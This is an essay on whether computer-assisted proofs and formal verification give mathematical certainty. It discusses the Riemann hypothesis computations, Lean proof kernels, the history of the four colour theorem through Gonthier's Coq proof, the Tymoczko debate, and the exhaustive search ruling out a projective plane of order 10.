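# Computer-assisted proofs and formal verification as grounds for certainty

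## What a proof is supposed to give and where a computer enters

A computer-assisted proof is a mathematical proof in which at least one step is a computation too long for a person to check by hand. Formal verification uses logic and computation to establish claims in precise mathematical terms, whether the claim is an ordinary theorem or the correctness of a program, a chip or a neural network. Proof has given mathematics a reputation for results that never need revising. Both methods raise the question of whether that reputation extends to a result that depends on a program having run correctly on a physical machine. Serious dispute over this question began with the 1976 proof of the four colour theorem.

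### Proof and evidence

On the usual account, a proof derives a statement by logical steps from axioms, the statements that a theory takes as its starting points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics* calls this the received view and finds it as early as Descartes. For example, an even number is twice some whole number, so any two even numbers can be written as 2a and 2b, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), which is also twice a whole number and therefore even. This argument covers infinitely many pairs because it doesn't depend on which numbers a and b are. Adding up a million pairs would not guarantee the result for the next pair.

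A proof guarantees that its conclusion is true, provided that the axioms are true and every step preserves truth. Axioms can be wrong. The logician Gottlob Frege, for example, tried to derive arithmetic from a system that turned out to contradict itself. But doubts about axioms apply equally to proofs by hand and proofs by machine, so they do not distinguish the two.

The Riemann hypothesis is an example of a claim with extensive evidence but no proof. It concerns the zeta function, which takes a point in a plane and returns another point, and whose zeros (the points at which it returns 0) encode how the prime numbers are distributed. Apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, all the zeros lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis is that these all lie exactly on the line down its middle, the critical line. *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a survey, lists 15 zeros checked by Gram in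 1903 and 1,104 by Turing in 1950. Platt and Trudgian (2020), in *The Riemann hypothesis is true up to $3 \cdot 10^{12}$*, reached 12,363,153,437,138.

A computer with limited precision can show that zeros lie exactly on the critical line by counting sign changes. Along this line, a rescaled version of the function takes real values, so it must have a zero wherever it changes sign. *Currently there are no reasons to doubt the Riemann Hypothesis* (2022) explains that a separate formula gives the total number of zeros in the strip up to a given height. If this total equals the number of sign changes up to that height, all of those zeros lie on the line. Rounding errors could make the count wrong. Two large counts from 2004 never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and Platt and Trudgian could not tell how the programs behind them kept rounding errors from accumulating. Their own program ran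 for about 7.5 million core hours and used interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range, rounded outwards so that it always contains the true value.

So the calculation does prove something, namely that the hypothesis holds up to a certain height. About the infinitely many zeros above that height it proves nothing. The 2026 survey calls such computations overwhelming evidence; the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson, in *When is a computer proof a proof?* (2023), observes that nobody accepts them as a proof. (In November 2026, as the Hindustan Times reported, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a formal proof of the full hypothesis, which is a different kind of thing from a longer list of zeros.)

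An example from the same part of mathematics gives a good reason to ask for more than checked cases. π(x) is the number of primes up to x, and li(x) is a smooth formula that estimates it. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the difference between the two changes sign infinitely often. Yet, as Platt and Trudgian note alongside this result, the estimate is too high for every x from 2 to 10^19. Anyone judging by those cases alone would bet heavily that it always is.

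The philosopher A. C. Paseau, in *Non-deductive Justification in Mathematics* (2023), still defends evidence short of proof. His main example is Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have confirmed it up to about 4 × 10^18, and larger even numbers tend to have more such sums. Every even number near 100,000 has at least 500. If an exception existed, we would expect to find it among the small numbers, which have few. This is a reasonable argument for believing the conjecture, and mathematicians do believe it. But the argument depends on a specific reason to think that small numbers are the most likely exceptions, and there was no such reason in the case of li(x).

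Paseau also argues that further checking can add only so much. If confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises with every case, the increases must shrink towards nothing because confidence cannot pass 1. Some finite initial stretch of cases therefore supplies nearly all the support that cases could ever give. He aims this argument at sceptics who discount small numbers, but it also implies that at some point checking another trillion zeros of the zeta function hardly matters. A proof differs from checking cases because it excludes exceptions of any size by reasoning that does not depend on size.

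### Three uses of a computer

Computers enter mathematics in several ways, and three of them matter for certainty.

One use of a computer in a proof is to finish a large but finite case check. A person first proves that an infinite problem reduces to a finite list of cases, and a program then checks them. The ternary Goldbach conjecture, that every odd number from 7 upwards is the sum of three primes, was proved this way. Vinogradov proved in the 1930s that it holds for all sufficiently large odd numbers, and Harald Helfgott proved it in full in 2013. *The ternary Goldbach conjecture is true* (2013) includes a way to settle the small numbers using zeros of the zeta function. Platt's earlier rigorous count of the zeros up to height 3.06 × 10^10 is enough for odd numbers up to about 1.2 × 10^27. This kind of computation is only evidence for the Riemann hypothesis, but it is a legitimate step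 in this proof because the step needs only the zeros up to a fixed height.

Another use of a computer is to check an existing proof step by step. In *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, Avigad, de Moura and colleagues distinguish this from finding a proof. Programs that search for proofs are built mainly for speed and may contain bugs. Checking a proof is a much narrower task, and an error in the search program does no harm if the checking program catches it.

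The remaining use is to prove that a program or a neural network has some property. Engineers describe the system mathematically and write a specification, the exact condition it must meet. Showing that the system meets this condition then means proving a theorem. A neural network is, mathematically, a long formula whose constants come from training. Testing a network on a million inputs leaves the same gap as checking a million pairs of even numbers, because the network may behave differently on the inputs between the tested ones. A neural network verifier is meant to close this gap by proving a condition for every input in a region. For example, it might prove that a network for avoiding aircraft collisions never gives a particular piece of advice when the other aircraft is far away.

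These uses overlap. A case check inside a proof is only as reliable as the program that performs it, so being sure of the theorem may require verifying the program. Sometimes checking the output is enough. Suppose a program searches for a long time and reports that 8,051 is not prime. If it also prints 83 × 97, nobody needs to study the program, because one multiplication confirms the claim. The factors are a certificate, which is a record of a computation that lets a separate, simpler program, or in this case a person with a pencil, confirm the result. For this reason De Mol (2012), in *Looking for Busy Beavers*, does not count a computer's discovery of a counterexample as a computer-assisted proof. Once the counterexample is known, the argument no longer depends on the computer. Certifying that something does not exist is harder, and the certificates can be enormous.

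### A formal proof, line by line

Proofs in mathematics journals mix ordinary language with symbols and skip steps that the writers expect a competent reader to supply. The reader usually can, but sometimes nobody has ever filled a particular gap. When Thomas Hales had a computer check a proof of the Jordan curve theorem, which says that a closed loop in the plane that does not cross itself has an inside and an outside, he found gaps that needed filling even in this familiar result.

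A formal proof leaves no such gaps. It is written in a logical language, in steps so small that a mechanical rule can check each one. People write and check formal proofs in programs called proof assistants, the best known of which are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light. Avigad and colleagues introduce Lean with the theorem that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true. The theorem is so simple that the reader can concentrate on the form of the proof.

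| Line of Lean | What it means |
|---|---|
| `theorem and_commutative (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=` | A name, then "let p and q be any two propositions", then the statement: "p and q" implies "q and p". The proof follows the sign `:=`. |
| `fun hpq : p ∧ q =>` | Suppose there is a proof of "p and q". Call it hpq. |
| `have hp : p := And.left hpq` | The left half of hpq is a proof of p. Call it hp. |
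| `have hq : q := And.right hpq` | The right half is a proof of q. Call it hq. |
| `show q ∧ p from And.intro hq hp` | Put the halves together in the other order. The result is a proof of "q and p", as the statement requires. |

If the writer had typed `hp hq` at the end instead of `hq hp`, the proof would have been of "p and q", which does not match the statement, and Lean would have rejected it. Lean checks the match by comparing forms, so the check works the same way whether p is about the weather or about primes.

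The kernel of a proof assistant makes the final decision on whether to accept a proof, and it is deliberately small. Other tools search for proofs and fill in tedious steps. These tools can be as complicated as needed because the kernel checks everything they produce, which must be written in a minimal language. A proof assistant that works this way is usually said to satisfy the de Bruijn criterion, as the programmer who publishes as ammkrn explains in *What is the kernel?*. Lean's kernel is also small enough for outsiders to write their own version and recheck the same proofs.

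Even a verified claim depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for the claim to hold: the logic, the kernel, the compiler, the hardware and the statement itself. *The Lean Language Reference*, Lean's official manual, describes a series of increasingly strict checks. The strictest is for proofs that may have been written to deceive, and the manual includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this group. This check builds the submitted proof in isolation and compares what it proves with a statement that a trusted person wrote beforehand. It still relies on five assumptions: that Lean's logic is sound, that the comparing tool works, that the isolation holds, that no single bug affects all the checkers at once, and that the trusted person wrote the right statement.

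### Knowing that and knowing why

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that a proof by computer is not a proof in the old sense, because nobody can survey it. A proof is surveyable if it is short and clear enough for a person to read through and check. Such a proof "needs nothing outside itself to be convincing", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him. To be convinced by a computation of a million steps, a person must also believe that the machine worked.

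Tymoczko concluded that theorems with such proofs are not a priori knowledge, which is knowledge justified without observation or experiment. Someone who follows the argument about 2a and 2b knows the result a priori, but someone who relies on a printout believes the result partly because they observed that a certain machine produced a certain output.

De Mol collects the replies to Tymoczko. Some philosophers deny that surveyability was ever essential to proof. Others accept that empirical evidence plays a part but deny that computers introduced it, and this seems the stronger reply. The proof of the classification of the finite simple groups fills thousands of journal pages and makes no essential use of computers, yet Alan Baker, in *Notes to Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics* (2025), judges that no single mathematician can effectively survey it. Paseau adds that most people who know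 that Fermat's Last Theorem is true know it because reliable sources told them. Tymoczko's argument does establish a distinction between the proof, which may be entirely deductive, and a person's access to it, which may depend on a machine or a colleague. Doubts about the access need different remedies from doubts about the logic.

A separate complaint is that computer proofs show that a theorem is true but not why, which led the mathematician Paul Halmos to compare them to oracles. The complaint is fair for many of them, but it is about understanding rather than certainty. A list of a billion checked cases may leave no room for doubt and still explain nothing. The proof about even numbers gives both certainty and understanding, since the factor 2 that comes out in front is the reason for the result. Whether a proof is formal does not determine whether a reader can understand it. Paulson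 points out that some formal proofs are perfectly readable, though he admits that most are not.

### Four questions

How much certainty a result deserves depends on four questions, which are best considered separately because a good answer to one does not help answer the others.

*Is the statement the intended one?* A kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, but it does not check that the statement says what mathematicians mean by it. A theorem's name has no effect on the check, so the kernel would have accepted the five lines above even if someone had called them `riemann_hypothesis`. Real mistakes are less obvious and tend to be in definitions. If a definition accidentally describes no object, every claim about "all such objects" is true but worthless. For a program or a network, the same question applies to the specification, which may be a condition that is easy to prove but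 has little to do with safety.

*Does the argument establish the statement?* For a formal proof, the kernel checks this, but its check is enough only if the author has not slipped in an extra assumption. Lean lets authors write `sorry` in place of a missing step and treats the gap as an axiom, so a careful reader has Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on. For a computer-assisted proof in ordinary prose, referees must judge whether the argument holds, including, for example, whether the list of cases is complete.

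*Did the checker and the machine work?* Kernels are programs, so they can have soundness bugs, which let a checker accept something false. *Lean4Lean* (2024) says that periodic news of such bugs in Rocq was one reason Lean's designers wanted a simpler kernel, and Lean's own kernel had one in July 2026. The main remedy is to run several independent checkers, since a false proof must then get past all of them.

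Whether the running system matches the mathematical model matters only for claims about machines. In *Trust*, ammkrn reproduces Mario Carneiro's list of what one must believe before applying a proof about a Lean program to the program that actually runs. The compiler must preserve the program's meaning when it translates Lean into C, and a second compiler must preserve it when translating C into machine code. Any hand-written replacement for part of the program must behave like the part it replaces. The hardware must then execute the result correctly, without errors such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit. The theorem is about a mathematical object, so it includes none of these conditions and would remain true even if every computer running the program failed.

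## The four colour theorem, 1976 to 2005

The four colour theorem says that any map in the plane can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Each region must be in one piece, because a map of empires with scattered territories can need more than four. Regions that touch only at a corner don't count as neighbours, since otherwise a circle cut into slices would need a different colour for every slice. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, traces the problem to 1852, when Francis Guthrie came up with it while colouring a map of counties and it reached his former teacher, the mathematician Augustus De Morgan. It stayed open until 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof that depended on a computer.

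Mathematicians usually replace the map with a drawing. They put a point, called a vertex, inside each region and draw a line, called an edge, between two vertices whenever their regions share a border. The degree of a vertex is the number of edges that meet there. The task is to colour the vertices so that no edge joins two of the same colour. Adding edges never makes this easier, so it is enough to prove the theorem for triangulations, which are drawings without crossings in which every face, including the outer one, has three sides.

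### Kempe's proof of 1879

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that mathematicians accepted for about ten years. It is short, and most of it is correct. Kempe supposed the theorem was false and considered a smallest counterexample, a triangulation that needs five colours and has as few vertices as possible. Four colours are then enough for any drawing with fewer vertices, and he tried to derive a contradiction from this.

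The argument starts with a count. Let V, E and F be the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. Euler's formula says that V − E + F = 2. Every face has three edges and every edge borders two faces, so 3F = 2E. Substituting F = 2E/3 into Euler's formula gives E = 3V − 6. Adding up all the degrees counts each edge twice, so the degrees add up to 2E = 6V − 12. Therefore

$$\sum_{v}(6-\deg v) = 6V-(6V-12) = 12.$$

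Because the total is positive, at least one vertex, v, has degree 5 or less. If v has degree 3 or less, the proof is easy, because we can remove v, colour the rest with four colours, then put v back and give it a colour that none of its neighbours has.

Suppose instead that v has degree 4 and that its neighbours, in order round v, are A, B, C and D. Remove v and colour the rest. If the neighbours use at most three colours, v can take an unused one. Otherwise, let A be red, B blue, C green and D yellow. The vertices reachable from A along red and green vertices only form what is called a Kempe chain. Swapping red and green throughout the chain causes no clash, because every vertex next to the chain but outside it is blue or yellow. If C is not in the chain, the swap turns A green and leaves C green, so v can be red. If C is in the chain, a path of red and green vertices runs from A to C, and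 together with v it forms a closed loop with B on one side and D on the other. No path of blue and yellow vertices can cross this loop, so swapping blue and yellow in B's chain turns B yellow and leaves D yellow, and v can be blue.

Kempe's mistake was in the argument for degree 5. Let v's neighbours, in order, be A (red), B (blue), C (red), D (green) and E (yellow). If B's blue–green chain does not reach D, or its blue–yellow chain does not reach E, swapping the colours in that chain frees blue for v. Otherwise, a blue–green path joins B to D and a blue–yellow path joins B to E. The path from B to D separates C from E, so Kempe turned C yellow by swapping red and yellow in its chain. The path from B to E separates A from D, so he also turned A green by swapping red and green in its chain. This seems to free red for v.

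Each swap is valid on its own, but making both may not be. Both paths contain blue vertices, so they can cross at one. Part of the path from B to E may then lie on C's side of the other path, and the first swap can turn some yellow vertices in that part red. If it does, nothing separates A from D, so A's red–green chain may reach D, and the second swap would then turn D red. Gonthier writes in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* that Kempe did not notice that changing one chain may scramble others.

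Percy Heawood found the gap in 1890. He also showed that Kempe's chains prove that five colours are enough, since with a fifth colour one swap always suffices. Peter Guthrie Tait had meanwhile published another proof, but *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time* (Calude, 2001) reports that it was also wrong. Kempe's argument was fully surveyable, yet experts who read it missed the error for a decade, which shows that readers able to check a whole proof can still miss its mistakes.

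### Unavoidable sets and reducible configurations

Later mathematicians kept Kempe's plan but changed his list of cases, which were a vertex of degree 3 or less, a vertex of degree 4, and a vertex of degree 5. These cases form an unavoidable set, because every triangulation contains at least one of them. Kempe tried to show that each case is reducible, meaning that it cannot occur in a smallest counterexample. If every member of an unavoidable set is reducible, there is no smallest counterexample and the theorem is true. Kempe's list fails only because nobody can prove by his method that a vertex of degree 5 is reducible.

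The remedy is to replace that vertex with larger pieces, called configurations. A configuration is a connected piece of a triangulation together with the degree of each of its vertices. In 1913 George Birkhoff showed that a diamond of four vertices of degree 5 is reducible, although the argument fails for a single vertex of degree 5.

The test of a configuration starts with the ring of vertices around it. If the configuration is removed, everything else can be coloured, because what remains is smaller than the smallest counterexample. Some colourings of the ring extend to the configuration inside. For each of the others, the test checks whether Kempe swaps outside the ring lead to a colouring that does extend. Because the outside is unknown, there must be a suitable swap for every way the chains might connect the vertices of the ring. Each colouring solved this way is added to the list of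 good ones, and the test repeats until it can add no more. If every colouring of the ring ends up on the list, the configuration is D-reducible. If some are left over, it may still be possible to replace the configuration with something smaller, so that only good colourings of the ring can arise.

The work grows quickly with the size of the ring. There are 3^14 + 3 = 4,782,972 ways to colour a ring of 14 vertices with four colours, and more than 387 million ways for a ring of 18. Heinrich Heesch, who developed the general method from the 1940s onwards, had a list that included rings of 18, which Gonthier writes were beyond the computers of the time.

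Heesch also supplied a method, called discharging, for proving that a list is unavoidable. In *The Four-Colour Theorem*, Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1994) use a particularly clear version. They give each vertex a charge of 10 × (6 − degree), so a vertex of degree 5 starts with 10, one of degree 6 with 0 and one of degree 7 with −10. By Kempe's count, the charges total 120. A set of rules then moves charge between neighbouring vertices. In the simplest rule, a vertex of degree 5 sends 2 units to each of its five neighbours. Moving charge does not change the total, so at least one vertex still has a positive charge at the end. It remains to show that every such vertex has a configuration from the list close to it.

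For vertices of high degree this takes a few lines. Robertson and colleagues prove by hand that, unless a configuration from their list appears, no neighbour sends a vertex more than 5 units in total. A vertex of degree d therefore ends with at most 10(6 − d) + 5d = 60 − 5d, which is not positive when d is 12 or more. They also handle degrees 5 and 6 by hand. Degrees 7 to 11 require a long case analysis.

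### What Appel and Haken's computer did

Appel and Haken succeeded by adjusting the discharging rules. They looked for rules that led only to configurations with small rings, and they used a rule of thumb from Heesch that predicted with about 90% accuracy whether a configuration was reducible. Bellenot, in *Color My World*, reports that they abandoned a configuration if the computer could not reduce it within 90 minutes on an IBM 360 or 30 minutes on an IBM 370. They then changed the rules so that the proof no longer needed that configuration. The abstract of their 1977 paper with John Koch, reproduced by Celebratio Mathematica, gives the largest ring size as 14. The whole computation took about 1,200 hours.

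Accounts of the proof differ on the number of configurations, partly because the set shrank after the announcement. Paulson gives 1,936, while Maths Careers gives 1,482. The program had to prove that no smallest counterexample could contain any of these configurations. Maths Careers makes a common mistake in describing the computer as colouring 1,482 maps with four colours. Four-colouring a small map is easy and proves much less, since it doesn't show that a larger map containing it can be four-coloured.

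The computer handled only reducibility. Appel and Haken proved unavoidability by hand, with more than 300 discharging rules and about ten thousand neighbourhoods to check. Paulson notes that Appel's 13-year-old daughter did much of this checking. He adds that people who worried about errors in the code seemed not to worry about errors in the hand checking. Readers found several small errors in the hand-checked part. Appel and Haken published an expanded version of the proof as a book in 1989.

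Many mathematicians disliked the proof. Calude quotes Pierre Deligne, a Fields Medalist: "I believe in a proof if I understand it, if it's clear." Deligne added that computers make mistakes too, and that theirs are much harder to find. Robertson and colleagues, who tried hardest to check the proof, thought that the use of a computer might be a necessary evil, but were more disturbed that, as far as they knew, nobody had independently checked the whole of the hand-written part.

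### The proof of 1997

In 1993 Robertson and colleagues set out to convince themselves that the theorem was true. They started to read Appel and Haken's proof but soon gave up. Checking reducibility alone would have meant typing in descriptions of some 1,400 graphs, and that was not the most controversial part of the proof. They decided it would be easier to find their own proof by the same method, and doing so took a year. The final version appeared in 1997, with 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules.

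Computers check both halves of this proof. For vertices of degree 7 to 11, the four mathematicians wrote the case analysis as about 13,000 lines that a program can read. A person could verify any single line but not, realistically, all of them. On a workstation of the time, the reducibility programs ran for about three hours and the unavoidability programs for about 20 minutes. Gašper Fijavž, a student of one of the referees, wrote his own programs in a different language, ran them on two computers with different processors, and got results that agreed with the original ones. This agreement is good evidence against a coding error or a faulty chip, but it would not reveal a mistake in the mathematics that both sets of programs assumed.

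Robertson and colleagues also noticed that the drawings of the 633 configurations in their paper might not match the file their programs read. In that case, the programs would have checked something other than what the paper describes. Comparing the two would have been another tedious task for readers, so the team made the file the official list and treated the drawings as illustrations. Because one lemma still relied on inspecting the drawings, they added a program that checks it for the configurations in the file.

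They also chose deliberately to use 633 configurations, although 591 would have been enough with every known method of reduction, and 609 with all but the slowest. The most general replacements can accidentally create an edge that joins a vertex to itself, which makes colouring impossible. They thought ruling this out by hand was too complicated and dangerous, so they accepted a longer list, and a longer computation, to make the safety check easier. Steinberger's *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) removed the need for this check with a still longer computation. Its 2,822 configurations are all D-reducible, so the proof needs no replacements.

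### Gonthier's formal proof

Even after 1997, a reader had to trust that the programs did what the paper claimed. *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986) had proposed proving mathematically that the theorem is true if a program answers yes, and having another program check that proof. Georges Gonthier, of Microsoft Research, did this in 2005 with the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. He reused the 633 configurations and 32 rules, but wrote new programs for the computations and formalised the surrounding mathematics.

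Gonthier's method relies on Coq's logic, which contains a small programming language and treats an expression as identical to the value it computes. A proof that 4 = 4 is therefore also a proof that 4 = 2 + 2. Gonthier wrote a program that tests whether a configuration is reducible, then proved that whenever the program returns "true", the configuration is reducible. After that, proving a particular configuration reducible takes two logical steps, and Coq runs the program to confirm the second. For one configuration with a ring of 14, a proof written out in full would have to cover more than 20 million cases, but Coq needed only an hour with this method. The complete proof took three days to check.

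Verifying the programs turned out to be the easiest part of the project. Gonthier had much more trouble proving facts about planar maps that look obvious in a picture, such as that cutting a planar map along a loop gives two planar pieces. A paper would normally cover such a step in one sentence.

Most papers on the theorem move quickly and informally from maps to graphs, and Gonthier at first planned to do the same. He later decided that the result would be much stronger if it covered ordinary maps, whose regions are sets of points in the plane. To confirm that Coq has checked the intended theorem, a reader needs to understand about 200 lines of definitions, including those for the real numbers. Provided that Coq works, the other 60,000 or so lines can't contain an error that matters.

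Gonthier proved the theorem for any number system that satisfies a list of axioms for the real numbers. If no such system existed, the theorem would apply to nothing, so he constructed one and proved that any other would be essentially the same.

The formal proof removed doubts about whether the human reasoning had a gap like Kempe's and whether the specially written programs computed what they should. It still relies on the processor, the operating system, Coq itself and the compiler that produced Coq. Gonthier argues that none of these was made for the four colour theorem and that people test them constantly in other work. Relying on such tools is an improvement, because errors in a widely used checker have more chances to be found than errors in a program used for only one theorem. Errors in a checker can still survive, as the soundness bugs in Coq show.

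### Can anyone know the theorem a priori?

The philosophical dispute began well before the formal proof. On the traditional view, which McEvoy (2022), in *Revisiting 'The New 4CT Problem'*, summarises, mathematical proofs are surveyable and convincing, and they give knowledge that is certain and a priori. Tymoczko's 1979 argument that knowledge of the four colour theorem is different has four premises:

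1. Nobody has surveyed the whole proof, so anyone who believes the theorem because of it relies on what a computer reported.
2. Relying on the report requires a further premise, that carefully written programs on such machines reliably give true results.
3. The evidence for this further premise is empirical.
4. Knowledge that depends on an empirical premise is a posteriori, the opposite of a priori.

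Tymoczko concluded that people know the four colour theorem a posteriori. He also held that a proof must be surveyable, so accepting Appel and Haken's work as a proof changes the concept of proof. He claimed that mathematicians knew the theorem in a new way, not that it was doubtful.

Tymoczko illustrated the point with a story, which Bondecka-Krzykowska (2004) retells in *The four-color theorem and its consequences for the philosophy of mathematics*. Mathematicians on Mars have a brilliant colleague called Simon. When a proof needs a step that nobody else can verify, they accept the step because Simon says it is true. Tymoczko thought appealing to a computer was similar. Bondecka-Krzykowska objects that a computer is not an authority of this kind, because people can inspect its program, run it on other machines, or write a different program and compare the results, as Fijavž did for the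 1997 proof. The objection shows that trust in a computer can have much better grounds than trust in Simon. But agreement between two machines is an observation, so it supports Tymoczko's claim that the grounds are empirical.

Paul Teller rejected Tymoczko's premise about the concept of proof in 1980, replying that surveyability is how people check a proof, not part of what makes it one. On his view, a sequence of steps that leads validly from axioms to a theorem is a proof even if it is too long for anyone to read. Womack (1993), in *The Crucial Role of Proof*, defends a similar position and adds that surveyability often conflicts with another ideal, that a proof should be formalisable. Writing out every logical step makes an argument easier for a machine to check but can make it far too long for a person. Teller's reply seems right about proofs, and it means that Appel and Haken did not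 need a new concept of proof. But it barely affects the argument about knowledge, because a proof may exist in Teller's sense while everyone's reason for believing that it exists is partly empirical.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, also in 1980, accepted that knowledge of the theorem is partly empirical but denied that this makes it different from earlier mathematical knowledge. Someone who multiplies two ten-digit numbers on paper and uses the answer in a proof relies on having calculated correctly and on the written figures not having changed. Their trust in the answer depends on experience of how reliable such calculations are. If Tymoczko's premises make the four colour theorem a posteriori, they make much of older mathematics a posteriori as well.

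Tymoczko's contrast is hard to maintain for facts about prime numbers. A person can work out mentally that 7 is prime, but needs paper for a five-digit number and a computer for one with a million digits. Bondecka-Krzykowska thinks it unreasonable to call some of these facts a priori and others a posteriori merely because of the tool used. She distinguishes two meanings of "a priori". If it means true in all possible worlds, every theorem qualifies, however it was proved. If it means that people can establish the truth without any help from the senses, the four colour theorem does not qualify at present. Tymoczko's argument is about the second meaning, so showing that the theorem is a priori in the first sense does not answer him.

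Tyler Burge's reply, from 1998, is more ambitious because it would preserve a priori knowledge in the second sense. He denied that relying on a computer requires a premise about its reliability. His argument starts from memory. In the middle of a long proof, a mathematician remembers having proved a lemma yesterday and uses it. She does not first test her memory and then argue that, since it is usually right, the lemma is probably true. She infers the next step from the lemma itself. Burge holds that people are entitled to rely on memory in this way unless they have a reason to doubt it, and that the resulting knowledge can still be a priori. A computer that carries out reasoning its users understand plays the same role. They infer the theorem from the mathematics that the machine worked through, and its reliability is not one of the steps. (Whether this could extend to AI systems whose workings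 nobody understands is a harder question.)

The distinction between relying on something and using its reliability as a premise is a good one, but the comparison with memory is less secure. People trust their memories before they have any evidence about them, and could hardly think otherwise. Nobody would have accepted the output of Appel and Haken's program without evidence that the program worked. A defender of Burge can answer that testing only shows that the machine can carry out the reasoning, and that the reasoning then provides the justification. But if the justification would be inadequate without the tests, it is hard to see why they are not part of it.

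Even if Burge is right, his conclusion would not make the theorem more certain, because a belief can have a priori support and still rest on a mistake. The entitlement he describes can be lost, for example when someone discovers that the machine was faulty. By the same standard, mathematicians in the 1880s may have been entitled to rely on Kempe's proof until Heawood found the flaw in it.

Gonthier's 2005 proof strengthens Teller's position. It also supplies the formal proof that Tymoczko had assumed existed. Bondecka-Krzykowska had pointed out in 2004 that nobody had yet written one.

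Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord argued in 2007 that Gonthier's proof also answers Tymoczko's argument about knowledge. They distinguish searching for a proof from checking it, and checking needs only one small, fixed program. A person with enough time and paper could follow the same checking rules, so they see no fundamental difference between the justification that such a proof gives and the justification from a surveyable one. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that computer proofs must depend on masses of special code, but it is less effective against Tymoczko's second premise. No person has carried out the three days of checking, so anyone who believes the theorem because of Gonthier's proof still relies on a report that a machine did it correctly. The evidence that Coq is reliable is stronger than the evidence for a program written in 1976, but it is of the same kind.

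## Exhaustive searches: the projective plane of order 10 and the Pythagorean triples problem

Appel and Haken's program confirmed that each configuration in a list had a certain property. Other computer-assisted proofs show that an object does not exist by having a program try every way of building it. If the program finds nothing, either the object does not exist or a mistake made the program skip it, and the empty result does not show which. Searches published in 1989 and 2016 both found nothing, but only the later one produced a certificate.

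### A plane with 111 points

A projective plane is a collection of points and lines in which any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines meet at exactly one point. (The definition also excludes trivial arrangements, such as one with all the points on a single line.) A finite projective plane has order n if every line contains n + 1 points, and it then has n² + n + 1 points and the same number of lines. The Fano plane, for example, has order 2, with seven points, seven lines and three points on each line. A plane of order 10 would have 111 points and 111 lines, with 11 points on each line.

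Geometers can construct a projective plane of any order that is a power of a prime, which covers 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. In *Can We Trust the Machine?*, a talk on auditing computer-assisted proofs, Bright (2026) explains why order 6 is impossible. Bruck and Ryser proved in 1949 that if a plane of order n exists and n leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 4, then n is the sum of two squares. This rules out order 6, because 6 leaves a remainder of 2 and is not the sum of two squares. The theorem does not settle order 10, because 10 = 1 + 9.

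A plane of order 10 amounts to a table with a row for each line and a column for each point, in which an entry is 1 if the point is on the line and 0 otherwise. Every row contains eleven 1s, and any two rows have a 1 in common in exactly one column. The table has 12,321 entries, far too many for a program to try every combination, but mathematicians found a way in through the theory of error-correcting codes. Add some of the rows together, column by column, counting 1 + 1 as 0. The result is a codeword, and its weight is the number of 1s in it. Around 1970 Assmus and Mattson worked out how the numbers of codewords of different weights would have to be related, without knowing whether there was such a plane at all. If $w_i$ is the number of codewords of weight i, then

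$$w_{19} = 24{,}675 + 141\,w_{12} - 27\,w_{15} + 7\,w_{16}.$$

A plane with no codewords of weight 12, 15 or 16 must therefore have exactly 24,675 of weight 19. To prove that no plane exists, it is enough to show that a plane cannot contain a codeword of any of these four weights. This is much easier than searching blindly, because a codeword of weight 19, for example, picks out 19 points whose arrangement is tightly constrained.

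Lam, Thiel and Swiercz completed the last and largest of these searches and reported it in *The Non-Existence of Finite Projective Planes of Order 10* (1989). MacWilliams, Sloane and Thompson excluded weight 15 in 1973. Lam's group excluded weight 12 in 1983 and in 1985 finished the work on weight 16 that Carter had begun in the 1970s.

For weight 19, six lines of the plane would each contain five of the 19 points, 37 lines would each contain three, and the other 68 would each contain one. There are 66 ways to place the points on the six lines, and theoretical arguments had already eliminated 21. For each of the other 45, a program listed the ways to add the 37 lines, counting two results as the same if reordering rows and columns turns one into the other. This gave 639,624 partial tables. The program then tried to extend each one by filling in more columns, in blocks of up to six.

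Computers at Concordia University handled 37 of the 45 cases, using the equivalent of 800 days on a VAX-11/780. The eight hardest ran on a CRAY-1A supercomputer for about 2,000 hours. The program never completed a fifth block, and Lam and colleagues concluded that there is no plane of order 10.

### Hardware errors and programming errors

Lam and colleagues told readers not to regard the result as a proof in the traditional sense. In *Is This Really the End?*, Lam calls it "only an experimental result" that desperately needs independent verification or, better, a theoretical explanation.

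The CRAY-1A reportedly made an undetected error about once every thousand hours. A typical error changes a random bit in memory, which may make the program lose a branch of the search without anyone knowing. At that rate, Lam expected two or three errors during the run, and his group found one by chance. After a hardware failure, Nick Patterson, who looked after the run, repeated the last 1,000 partial tables before the failure, and the counts for the final table differed from the original ones. Lam asks how anyone should receive a proof that is "almost guaranteed to contain several random errors".

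His answer is that the search had many chances to find a plane. The plane would contain 24,675 codewords of weight 19, each leading to one of about half a million partial tables. In the worst case they all lead to the same table, and an error would hide the plane only if it affected that table. The chance of this is about 1 in 500,000 for a given random error, and about 6 in a million for three errors. (Only 296,358 of the tables went to the Cray, so 1 in 300,000 would be closer for those, but this changes little.) The real chance is probably much lower, because earlier work had shown that the plane would have no symmetries. Its codewords are therefore likely to lead to at least two different tables, and errors would have to affect all of them to hide the plane.

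This is a good argument about hardware errors, because flipped bits occur at random. It doesn't work for programming errors, which recur whenever the same circumstances do. A bug that makes the program overlook a certain pattern will do so in every table, so the program may miss the plane every time it should have found it.

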